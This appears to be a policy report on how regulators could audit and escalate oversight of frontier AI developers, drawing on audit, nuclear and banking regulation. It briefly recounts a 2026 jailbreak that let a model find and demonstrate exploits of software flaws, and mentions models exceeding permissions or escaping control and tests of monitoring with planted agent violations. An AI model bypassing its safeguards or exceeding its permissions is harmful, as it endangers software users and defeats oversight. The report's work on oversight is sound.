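Illinois's SB 315 requires large AI developers to undergo an annual audit, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and checks whether the developer complies with the act and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the act requires screening for conflicts of interest and publication of the report.

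These are compliance audits, so an auditor could truthfully give a clean report to a developer that promised one day of testing and carried it out.

Connecticut is trying the idea more cautiously, through a pilot in which officials may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. Fathom no longer wants all verification to be voluntary. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* favours making verification mandatory for catastrophic risks and keeping it voluntary, with incentives to take part, for ordinary harm to people and property.

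### An industry body under public supervision

Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, proposes that AI developers regulate one another. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American firms must join before they can trade securities for customers. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can change them. Members can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

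Because membership in the industry body would be compulsory, its rules would relieve competitive pressure much as a national minimum rule would. Competing companies that agreed on their own to slow down might break antitrust law, but a statute could protect them. Thomas proposes building on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group through which most leading developers already share safety information, and creating a new federal agency to supervise it.

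He also expects such a body to know more and move faster than a government department. It could borrow safety researchers from its members and use their fees to pay market salaries. FINRA's member fees already give it a budget of $1.3 billion. Some minor FINRA rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. A body for AI could update its tests in the same way. If a developer released a model without finishing the required tests, the body could suspend the model, and the government agency could go to court if the body failed to act.

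Thomas acknowledges that this model has produced scandals. In the 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq exchange avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC afterwards required more outsiders on governing boards. AI developers might similarly benefit from keeping a standard low.

The small number of companies makes this more likely. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so no single firm has much influence over it, while an AI body might have a dozen. Thomas would give each a board seat, so an independent majority would require at least thirteen outside directors, all able to resist pressure from some of the richest companies in the world. He replies that a handful of companies would also be easier for the agency and the public to watch. That would help catch a company that hides its conduct from the others, but it would not help when all the companies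 want to keep a rule weak.

His plan also has developers both draft the standards and check compliance, which ARI treats as separate questions. The agency would have to notice when a draft was too weak, so it would need much of the expertise that the industry body was supposed to supply.

### Insurers with money at stake

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers under the leading IVO proposals. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that wrongly approves a developer may have to pay for the damage, whereas a verifier would keep its fee and perhaps its client. The insurer therefore has a reason to inspect carefully, charge risky developers more and refuse the worst. A developer that no insurer would cover could not lawfully operate.

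Having insurers do the checking deals with the verifier's incentive more directly than any conflict-of-interest rule, but insurers have to be able to judge the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers can't see which AI models their customers use or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and insurers still did not develop a way to verify their customers' security. Thomas notes that cyber insurers have recently reduced risk, but mainly by making customers adopt long-established precautions such as installing software updates promptly. Frontier AI has few such precautions.

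The size of the possible losses is a more basic difficulty. According to Thomas, all the private insurers of American nuclear plants together offer policies of only $500 million, with a government scheme providing further cover. If an AI developer had the same private cover and its model did $50 billion of damage, the insurer would pay 1 per cent, the same amount it would pay for a $500 million accident. It would therefore have little reason to prefer safeguards that prevent the larger disaster. The developer might not be able to pay the rest. Compulsory insurance therefore seems better suited to serious but limited harm than to the catastrophes that frontier AI laws mainly address.

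### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing how checkers are paid comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. Some industrial plants there had to commission a yearly environmental audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor.

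The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. For plants under the new system, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution properly.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated some of the measurements.
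- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate received more money.

Independent teams also took measurements at plants under the old system, which showed that ordinary audits were dishonest. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the independent measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just under the limit.

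Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report that a plant met the standard when it did not. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the terms of the job mattered more than the auditors' own honesty.

The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with those of plants under the old system, a modest effect (a standard deviation measures how widely plants differ). The plants that had been polluting most made the largest reductions. They had good reason to worry about a truthful report, because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its utilities.

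Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the results can't show how much each contributed. A law that copied only the central pool might achieve much less.

### Applying the results to a handful of developers

The Gujarat results are evidence against letting developers hire their own checkers, as both the Illinois audit and California's voluntary scheme do. The plants' auditors could lose a client by telling the truth. An AI auditor has more to lose, since a single frontier developer might provide a large part of its business.

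A fund that collects the fees would remove only part of this pressure. In ARI's second phase, developers' fees pass through a fund run by the regulator, but each developer still chooses its verifier, so a lenient verifier would still get more work. Phase three, in which the government assigns the verifier, is much closer to the Gujarat design. The proposal in Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* is also much closer, since the fund would choose the assessors as well as pay them.

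Random assignment works less well when there are few companies. In Gujarat, an auditor could lose one plant and receive another. If there are seven frontier developers and three competent verifiers, each verifier will soon have worked for most of the developers and may hope for consulting work or jobs from any of them. ARI would rotate verifiers, restrict movement between jobs, and cap the share of a verifier's income that comes from one developer. A cap below 20 per cent would exclude a specialist that worked only for five frontier developers, because at least one of them would have to provide 20 per cent or more of its income.

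Repeat measurements are also harder to interpret for AI models than for chimney emissions. Two technicians at the same chimney measure much the same thing, so a large gap between their results suggests that one of them lied or was careless. But two honest teams can get quite different results from the same AI model if one is better at drawing out its abilities. A regulator could keep a copy of the tested model and its records and have another team repeat the work, but it would have to compare the methods as well as the scores before accusing anyone. ARI would review any marked difference between two examinations and withdraw accreditation only if it found bad faith.

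The experiment also had a legal limit on emissions to measure against. Better-paid auditors could tell the regulator whether a plant exceeded the limit, but they were not asked whether it protected people's health. The results therefore support delegating compliance checks, on the right terms, but provide very little evidence on whether private verifiers would judge adequacy well.

### Choosing between the designs

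The table compares the four designs as their advocates describe them. A wrong approval means the checker passed a developer whose safeguards then failed.

| Design | Independence | Expertise | Capacity | Who bears the cost of a wrong approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government examiners | No client to please, but exposed to capture and political pressure | Good if the government can pay for it | Limited by budgets and examiners' time | The victims and the public; officials risk their reputations |
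| Licensed verifiers | Weak if developers choose them, better if the regulator assigns them | Close to the technology and free to pay market salaries | Small today, and might grow with demand | The victims, and the verifier if the law lets them sue it |
| Supervised industry body | Members sit on the board, with outside directors and an agency above them | Probably the best, because members lend their own staff | Paid for by members and able to start from an existing group | The victims; members may face tighter rules |
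| Compulsory insurance | Own money at stake, but competing for premiums | Poor at present | Limited by how much insurers can afford to lose | The insurer up to the policy limit, then the developer, the victims or the state |

Liability rules can greatly change the last column. Ball's private governance would protect developers from some lawsuits, so when a private body made a mistake, the victims of misuse would bear more of the loss. ARI would give developers no legal protection for passing an examination. It might protect verifiers at first, to help a market develop, while the government examined the same risk area. Once officials relied mainly on the verifiers' work, ARI would reduce that protection, and a careless verifier could then have to pay.

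These designs can be combined. Government examiners seem the best choice for judging whether safety measures are adequate, because that judgement determines how much risk the public bears, and the public can at least hold officials to account for it. Private verifiers could do much of the compliance checking if the regulator chose them, paid them and repeated some of their tests. Insurance might cover smaller losses. Illinois could move in this direction without waiting for a federal law by choosing each developer's auditor itself and billing the developer.

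## How oversight is stepped up and down

The regulator needs a way to match its response to a developer's conduct, and the developer needs a way back to ordinary treatment once it has fixed the problem. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer promised to test a new model for two weeks before using it internally, but its engineers started using it after four days. The regulator could telephone the company's safety officer, fine the company, or order it to switch the model off. The company can ignore a regulator that always chooses the mildest response, but if every violation brings the harshest one, the company will hire lawyers and stop volunteering information.

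### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known scheme for stepping oversight up and down is the enforcement pyramid. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* gives an example that starts with persuasion. If persuasion fails, the agency sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it. The width of each layer represents how often the agency uses that response, so it uses persuasion, at the base, most. Braithwaite's theory is about the pyramid's shape, and the particular steps would differ between industries.

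The rule for moving between steps is tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory. John Scholz, an American political scientist, modelled regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. In his model, the agency should cooperate until the company cheats, then punish it, and forgive it as soon as it complies again. A company that expects to deal with the same agency for years will usually gain more from cooperating than from repeated fights.

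Braithwaite reached the same rule without Scholz's assumption that companies care only about cost. He had interviewed managers in coal mining, drug manufacture and nursing homes, and thought that most of them wanted both to make money and to obey the law, with the stronger motive varying from day to day. If an agency only persuades, companies will exploit it when they care more about money. If it mostly punishes, it insults the managers who were trying to comply, and they start to resist.

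Beginning with persuasion also has practical advantages. It takes fewer resources than prosecution, and a mining inspectorate that prosecutes everybody will spend more time in court than in mines. It suits fields such as AI, where detailed rules soon go out of date. It also gets inspectors better information. Ayres and Braithwaite describe mine safety managers who took friendly inspectors aside, told them about a danger that head office had refused to pay to fix, and asked them to insist that it be dealt with. A developer's head of safety might do the same, but probably not with an official who was looking for someone to prosecute.

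Persuasion depends on what the company thinks will happen if it refuses. An agency whose only real power is to revoke a licence has a weak threat, because nobody believes it will take a television station off the air over a minor breach. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine five offences of increasing seriousness and only two penalties. The public would consider both penalties too harsh for the two mildest offences, so those go unpunished. For the worst offence, both penalties may be too small to outweigh what the company gains. An agency with a wider range of responses can match each offence with one it could actually use.

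Intermediate steps also discourage delay. A company that expects to negotiate may sensibly hold out even when complying would be cheap, because waiting postpones the cost and might win concessions. It has less reason to wait if each refusal brings a larger penalty and more inspections.

The effect of a severe top step is less certain. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, concluded that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would obey if they believed that the government would punish the 5 per cent, though this was one official's impression. Braithwaite also drew on a study of 96 Australian regulators, which found that some, including the central bank, had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. He calls these agencies "Benign Big Guns". But the study could not measure whether they achieved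 more than other agencies, and he presented the theory as tentative.

He has since narrowed it. In *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, he cites evidence that nonviolent resistance to governments succeeds about twice as often as armed struggle, and accepts that a violent last resort can therefore make persuasion less effective. Switching off an AI model isn't violence, so this exception doesn't apply directly, but it does show that a harsher top step is not always better.

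### When to skip steps

Ayres and Braithwaite presume that an agency should try the lower steps until they fail, but the presumption has exceptions. Tit-for-tat depends on repeated dealings, so persuasion won't work on a company that wants only profit and will never deal with the agency again. It also won't work on a company whose owners would rather go out of business than obey. If fines don't move such owners either, the agency needs sanctions that remove the company's ability to do harm, such as suspending its licence. An offence may also be so serious that a mild response would be absurd.

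Another reason to skip steps, which matters more for AI, is that tit-for-tat lets every company cheat once before the agency retaliates. That is tolerable if the result is a badly run nursing home, which inspectors can put right next month, but not if it is a stolen model or one that has escaped its developer's control.

When the possible harm is irreversible, officials should start at a higher level of oversight, even with a company that has always cooperated. Good faith makes a company more likely to fix a fault, but it doesn't limit the damage the fault can do in the meantime. Officials can still recognize that good faith in other ways. For example, they might order the company to stop using the model immediately without fining anyone, then let it resume as soon as examiners have checked the repair.

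### When a sanction deters

A simple condition shows which threats should change a company's mind. Suppose the company cares only about money. It will comply if

c < p × q × L

where c is the cost of complying, p is the chance that officials detect a violation, q is the chance that they then use the sanction, and L is the loss the sanction would cause.

In a hypothetical case, a developer with annual revenue of $47 billion would lose $50 million from the delay if it finished the two weeks of tests. If it skipped them, officials would have a 20 per cent chance of noticing. The table compares four sanctions, counting only lost revenue as the loss from a halt.

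| Sanction | Loss to the company (L) | Expected cost if officials always use it (p × L) | Chance of use needed to deter (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of $1 million | $1 million | $0.2 million | Cannot deter |
| One-day halt | About $129 million | About $26 million | Cannot deter |
| Fine of 3 per cent of yearly revenue | $1.41 billion | $282 million | Above about 18 per cent |
| One-month halt | About $3.9 billion | About $783 million | Above about 6.4 per cent |

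California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, a fiftieth of the cost of complying, so it would not deter violations even if better auditing let officials catch every offender.

A large penalty fails to deter if nobody expects officials to use it. A month's halt would anger customers and investors, and politicians would worry about foreign competitors. If the company puts the chance of a halt at 2 per cent, the expected cost is only about $16 million, and it skips the tests. A $600 million fine that officials impose half the time has an expected cost of $300 million, which is enough to make the company run them. This is why the pyramid has penalties in the middle that officials are more likely to impose.

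The condition leaves out several factors. A halted company saves some costs and may recover some sales later, so lost revenue overstates the immediate loss, but customers who leave may never return. Injured people might sue whether or not the regulator acts. Executives also care more about reputation than the formula implies. Those who had been through publicity crises told Braithwaite and his colleague Brent Fisse that they highly valued their own and their company's good name, although few thought profits had suffered. The person making the decision may also not bear the loss. If a head of research earns a bonus for an early launch and the shareholders pay the fine, her incentives differ from the company's.

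Repeated dealings make being caught worse for a company, because officials will watch it more closely next time. They may also lower q. In the Australian study, agencies were less inclined to prosecute when they oversaw few companies in one industry, kept sending the same inspectors, and recruited inspectors from that industry. An AI regulator would probably meet all three conditions. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that the conditions that foster cooperation also foster capture and corruption. An official who has worked amicably with a developer for three years may find it hard to propose a halt, even though the threat of a halt is what makes friendly conversations work.

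### The nuclear action matrix

Officials are less likely to hesitate if someone has decided in advance how to respond to each level of performance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this with a table called the action matrix. Inspectors grade each significant problem at a reactor as Green (very low safety significance), White (low), Yellow (moderate) or Red (high). Companies also report performance indicators every quarter, graded in the same colours. The worst combination of colours places the plant in one of the table's five columns, which are set out in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026).

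| Column | What puts a plant there | What normally follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Nothing worse than Green, apart from White problems the company found itself | Standard inspections |
| 2. Regulatory response | White findings or indicators | The company analyses the causes, and inspectors review its analysis |
| 3. Degraded performance | One Yellow | Inspectors also check for themselves how far the problem extends, and senior officials hold a public meeting with the company |
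| 4. Multiple or repetitive degradation | Two or more Yellows, or one Red | A much broader inspection, an outside review of the company's safety culture, written commitments and a meeting with the commissioners |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the company can or will protect the public | An order to shut down |

The colours are based on risk estimates where engineers can make them. For many reactor findings, the boundaries have traditionally depended on how much a problem adds to the yearly chance of core damage. An increase of one in a million separates Green from White, one in 100,000 separates White from Yellow, and one in 10,000 separates Yellow from Red. Engineers can calculate these figures, at least roughly, because they have detailed models of each plant and decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail.

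The procedure makes it hard for a company to benefit from stalling. A finding still counts while the company appeals against its colour. It also counts from the start of the quarter in which inspectors told the company about the problem, even if they decide the colour months later. The NRC gives the example of a plant in column 3 whose one Yellow finding closes in the middle of the first quarter. In March inspectors identify another problem, which they grade Yellow by the end of June. Because the new finding counts from 1 January, it overlaps with the first, and the plant moves to column 4.

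The matrix also rewards candour. Under rules that took effect in May 2026, a White problem that the company finds itself does not move the plant out of column 1, though the company must still analyse the causes and inspectors will review its work. NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) lists this change along with others, including new criteria for entering columns 2, 3 and 4. An AI regulator would have even more reason to reward candour, because it would depend heavily on companies looking for faults in their own models.

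A possible weakness of the current criteria is that White findings alone don't move a plant to column 3, however many it collects. A company with a dozen small problems may also have a large one, bad management, which the colours would not show. NRC tracks findings that share a theme, such as human performance, but separately from the columns.

Inspectors use judgement to grade findings, and NRC uses it to decide whether a plant belongs in column 5, where the criteria include a pattern of managers failing to fix earlier problems. Between those two steps, the expected response is mostly settled. Staff who want to depart from it, including by taking no action, need approval from the agency's most senior official, who must tell the commissioners.

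### Prompt corrective action for banks

American banking law ties many of the regulator's duties to a bank's capital levels. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, officials let insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the eventual losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with this system, called prompt corrective action.

The number is a bank's capital, what would be left for its owners after it paid its debts. A bank with $100 of assets and $96 of debts has $4 of capital, or 4 per cent of its assets. The table uses the simplest of several ratios, the leverage ratio, with thresholds in force since 2015. Banks must also meet ratios that give riskier assets more weight, and a bank's worst result determines its category.

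| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5 per cent or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 4 but under 5 per cent | Limits on some less stable kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | Under 4 per cent | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, may not grow freely, and needs permission for acquisitions and new branches |
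| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 3 per cent | The regulator must do more, such as ordering a share sale or a merger, or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2 per cent or less | The regulator must normally put the bank into receivership or a similar arrangement within 90 days |

In receivership, an official takes control of the bank to sell it or wind it up. The 2 per cent trigger is meant to start that process while the bank still has some capital left, so that its owners bear the loss before the public deposit insurance fund does. A regulator can treat a bank as one category lower because of unsafe practices, and can delay receivership if it records why another course would be better.

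The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed how prompt corrective action performed during the financial crisis in *Bank Regulation* (2011). Every bank that entered the process because of low capital and then failed caused a loss to the insurance fund. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never entered the process. By this measure, prompt corrective action did not achieve Congress's main aim.

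GAO explained that a bank can lend recklessly for years while its capital ratio looks healthy, because the ratio drops only when the bank admits that borrowers won't repay. By then the money may be gone. Regulators had often seen the bad lending earlier, but their enforcement was inconsistent. GAO recommended that they consider extra triggers tied to unsafe practices, which would require action before capital fell.

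The comparison is good evidence that an automatic rule acts only as early as the measurement that triggers it. It doesn't show that the system was useless, because banks that entered the process may have differed in other ways from banks that failed without entering it, and nobody knows how large the losses would have been without the system. Officials told GAO that the system had helped them close banks in an orderly way and had pushed others to raise capital.

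### Silicon Valley Bank

Discretion lets supervisors act on warning signs before any ratio changes, but at Silicon Valley Bank they saw many of the signs and acted too slowly.

Silicon Valley Bank held large amounts of long-dated bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they became nervous. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss on a sale of bonds. The next day customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and on 10 March regulators closed the bank.

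Prompt corrective action never applied to the bank because its leverage ratio was around 8 per cent at the end of 2022, well within the top category. The ratio was that high partly because accounting rules let the bank value many of its bonds at the price it had paid for them.

The Federal Reserve examined its own conduct in *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. In late 2021, supervisors had criticised its planning for a sudden loss of deposits. They were preparing to lower its rating for interest-rate risk when it failed. The Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and hadn't done enough to make it quickly fix the problems they did find.

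Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce burdens on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Either pressure can seem reasonable at the time. A supervisor who waits another month for better evidence may reach a sounder conclusion, and usually nothing terrible happens in the meantime. Intervening early brings immediate complaints, and if the intervention succeeds, nobody can prove it was necessary.

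In the deterrence condition, p was high and q was low for Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's managers knew what the supervisors thought, but they seem to have had little reason to expect that leaving a finding open would soon be worse for them than fixing it.

The two banking cases suggest letting officials judge whether a fault exists and how serious it is, but using fixed rules to limit how long they may wait for it to be fixed. If the company hadn't fixed the fault by a set date, oversight would rise by one step unless a named senior official signed a statement explaining why it should not. Such a rule would probably have forced supervisors to make a decision about the findings they already had, though it would not have helped anyone predict how interest rates would affect the bank's bonds.

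The rule might lead examiners to stop opening findings, because each one would start a countdown, or to give companies deadlines that are too generous. Their managers would have to check for both, perhaps by having a second team re-examine some companies that had no findings.

### How a company earns its way down

A company has a reason to cooperate only if cooperating eventually ends the extra oversight. But if officials ease it whenever the numbers improve, a company can fix the symptoms but not the cause, then return to its old practices once the inspectors leave.

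The NRC guards against this by requiring an inspection before a plant moves down. If a performance indicator turns White and returns to Green three months later, the agency opens a substitute White finding, which keeps the plant in column 2 until inspectors are satisfied that the company understands the causes and has dealt with them. If they are not satisfied, the company must have another inspection.

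Leaving column 4 takes longer. The company's commitments go into a letter, which should state as clearly and objectively as possible what it must do to leave the column. The plant stays there until inspectors have confirmed that the company has done these things, even if every original finding has closed. Officials look for lasting improvement and no similar faults. Real improvement typically takes more than several quarters, according to NRC guidance. For up to two years after the plant leaves the column, officials may keep some of the extra oversight, including up to 200 hours of additional inspection.

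A plant in column 5 can't restart until the NRC is satisfied. The commissioners themselves meet the company's senior managers to discuss what has to happen before then.

Banks can move up a category faster, because raising enough new capital increases their capital ratio at once. To guard against a brief recovery, the law requires a company that controls an undercapitalised bank to guarantee, up to a limit, that the bank will carry out its recovery plan until it has been adequately capitalised for four consecutive quarters.

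An AI developer might go through several generations of models in a year, so it could make more sense to measure probation in model launches than in months. If a developer had skipped tests, examiners might review its next three decisions on internal use in full before returning to random checks. Because the developer could end probation sooner by launching models more often, the rule would also need a minimum period, and at least one of the three launches would have to involve a model capable enough to be a real test.

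### An illustrative ladder for AI developers

The ladder below is an illustration, not any government's plan. It assumes a regulator that has the legal powers listed and can grade the significance of faults as low, moderate or high.

| Step | What puts a developer there | What the regulator does | How the developer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary oversight | No open fault, or only low ones it reported itself | Checks a sample of decisions | Not applicable |
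| 2. Closer checks | A low fault that officials found | Asks for an analysis of the causes and checks the repair | Examiners confirm the repair |
| 3. Corrective order | A moderate fault, or a low one still unrepaired after 60 days | Orders the repair and reviews every decision on internal use | Three sound decisions over at least six months |
| 4. Prior consent | A second moderate fault, a high one, or a breach of the order | Requires permission before the developer uses any new model | A year of compliance and an outside review |
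| 5. Takeover of a decision | Repeated breaches, or evidence that the developer can't or won't control the risk | Makes the decision itself, or appoints someone to make it | A formal finding that the developer is fit to decide again |

An emergency halt would be separate from this sequence. Officials could order one at any step if a model posed an immediate danger, even against a developer with a perfect record. The halt would not by itself move the developer to a higher step.

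The developer that promised two weeks of tests and did four days might stay at step 1 if its safety officer reported the lapse and the model proved harmless. If an auditor found the lapse, the regulator would ask why it had happened. If the company blamed an unclear procedure and promised to rewrite it, but still hadn't done so after 60 days, the regulator would issue an order, and examiners would start reading the test records before every internal launch. If the company then skipped tests on another model, it would need permission to use the next one. Until that point, the company would have made these decisions itself, and it would have had several chances to keep doing so.

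### What could replace the capital ratio

Most of the triggers in that ladder depend on someone judging how serious a fault is. Bank regulators, by contrast, can start from a bank's capital level. It has the same definition for every bank, outside accountants check it, and it is directly tied to failure because a bank without capital can't absorb losses. No measure of an AI developer has all these qualities.

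Scores on tests for dangerous capabilities are a weak basis for setting the level of oversight, because they mostly measure the model rather than the developer's safeguards. A developer with a very capable model and excellent safeguards may warrant less intervention than a careless developer with a weaker model. Tying oversight to the scores would also reward superficial testing, since testers who give up early can miss dangerous capabilities and report lower scores.

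Officials might instead count how often a company's models exceed their permissions, for example per million tasks. This would be a closer measure of what worries them. But, as with incident reports, a company that monitored its agents badly would have a low count because it would miss violations.

A better measure might be how many planted violations the company catches. Without warning the monitoring staff, examiners could have an agent attempt a forbidden but harmless action inside a controlled copy of the company's systems, then record whether anyone noticed and how long it took. The Australian drug manager who slipped understrength samples into his own laboratory used the same method. Officials could compare the results between companies and would not have to wait for a real accident. However, the tests would cover only misbehaviour that examiners had thought of, and companies might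 tune their monitoring to the usual tests, so examiners would have to keep inventing new ones.

The number and age of unrepaired faults would be the easiest measure to adopt. Officials can count them from the first day, and at Silicon Valley Bank the count gave a warning that the capital ratio did not. But the count measures how seriously a company treats its regulator rather than how dangerous its models are. A developer could fix every fault that officials found on time and still build a model that nobody knew how to control.

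The nuclear approach of grading each fault may therefore suit AI better than a single ratio, as long as nobody mistakes the grades for measurements. A Yellow finding at a reactor can rest on an estimated change in the chance of core damage, but a "moderate" finding at an AI developer would for now be an expert's opinion, and another expert might call it low. Until the science improves, it would be safer to tie the automatic steps to facts few people could dispute, such as a missed deadline, a skipped test or a refusal to let examiners in. Officials would then have to justify each grading of danger in writing, and the company could challenge their reasons.

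## Corrective orders and emergency halts for AI developers

A corrective order lets a developer keep using a model while fixing the defect, but an emergency halt requires the developer to shut the model down before fixing it. If a company keeps cutting its two weeks of tests short, an official might order it to rewrite its procedure and repeat the tests within a month. If a model that wasn't fully tested starts breaking into other companies' computers, the official will want it switched off that afternoon.

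Corrective orders and emergency halts need different procedures because mistakes in them do different amounts of harm. A needless corrective order wastes some engineers' time, and the company can usually contest it beforehand without endangering anyone. A needless halt can do far more harm and cut off customers who did nothing wrong, but a halt that comes after a month of argument may be useless. A law can therefore require a hearing before a corrective order, but it may have to let a halt take effect before the hearing and limit how long it lasts until then.

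The company carries out both corrective orders and emergency halts itself, mainly for practical reasons. It controls the model's weights and the computers that run them, and its staff know which products will fail when the model stops. A government-operated off switch would also give hackers a new target. A halt overrides the company's choice to run one model, but the company still works out how to make that model safe and makes all its other decisions.

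### What the European Commission can order

The EU AI Act sets out how the European Commission can escalate from requesting information about a general-purpose model to taking it off the market. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the model's developer to supply documents and information. If these aren't enough to assess whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

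Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Its AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before any of these steps. If the developer offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The result is much like a corrective order that the company drafted itself, and resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation.

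The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine under Article 101. A developer also risks a fine under that article if it withholds information, gives misleading answers or refuses access for an evaluation.

The Act has no separate procedure for emergencies, but the Commission could still act fairly quickly because the dialogue is optional. The Act also adopts a rule from EU product law that normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment on a measure, but lets officials act first and hear the company later if the matter is urgent.

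The larger gap is that restriction, withdrawal and recall don't clearly apply to a model that a company is still training or uses only in-house, like the prototype behind the Medicare incident. All three concern a model's availability on the market. Article 93 also sets no time limit on a restriction. The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how it will use them.

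### The June 2026 export controls

The United States had no comparable sequence in June 2026, when its government decided that two of Anthropic's models were too dangerous to leave on sale. Early that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had responded to President Trump's order on voluntary testing by proposing compulsory third-party testing and a government power to block high-risk releases, neither of which the order contained.

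About two weeks later, his own company lost two models when the government used a power that Congress had not designed for the purpose. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. The jailbreak allowed the model to find security flaws in software and demonstrate how to exploit them, according to Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). According to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the jailbreak with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, voluntarily. Amodei refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify withdrawing them from everybody.

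The Commerce Department then imposed export controls that restricted only foreign nationals' access to the models. Some of Anthropic's own employees were foreign, and the company could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it removed public access to both models worldwide. American customers lost access too, although the controls did not apply to them.

White House officials first said they would allow the models back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible. On 26 June, after two weeks of negotiation, the department let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked the particular jailbreak, and it was working with Amazon,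 Microsoft and Google on shared standards for grading the severity of jailbreaks. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, warned that his department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic did not meet its commitments.

Near the end of the month, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of organisations that officials had vetted. OpenAI had not planned to do this but agreed. In a leaked memo, Sam Altman said this was not the company's preferred way to release a model and that he hoped to develop a more sustainable process with the government.

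The government had a serious reason to act. A jailbreak can spread as soon as someone posts it online, and officials could not have known on the first day whether anyone outside Amazon had found this one. They first tried a milder step, asking Anthropic to withdraw the models. The intervention probably sped up the repair, since Anthropic had a new safeguard in place within about two weeks.

Critics objected mainly to the process. Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick asking what legal basis he had and when access would return. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with developers in Canada, sued the government and called the harm to its business "existential". Ball, who had written much of the administration's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, said the approval requirements "change constantly" and were secret even from the administration. Anthropic accepted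 that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The lack of published steps also made the episode worse in practical ways. Export controls restrict access by nationality, but the danger here was what the model would do for any user. A purpose-built law could have let officials order Anthropic to disable the model's ability to find security flaws until the company had blocked the jailbreak. With a published standard, Anthropic would also have known from the start what it had to fix. Instead, officials first demanded a guarantee that perhaps nobody could give, then a repair that took days or weeks.

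Secrecy also made it hard to rule out a bad motive, because outsiders had no written finding to examine. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, and many people thought a presidential memorandum that month on military use of AI was aimed at the company. The limits on GPT-5.6 are evidence against the idea that officials were singling Anthropic out, because OpenAI was not in the same position.

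### What the American proposals would change

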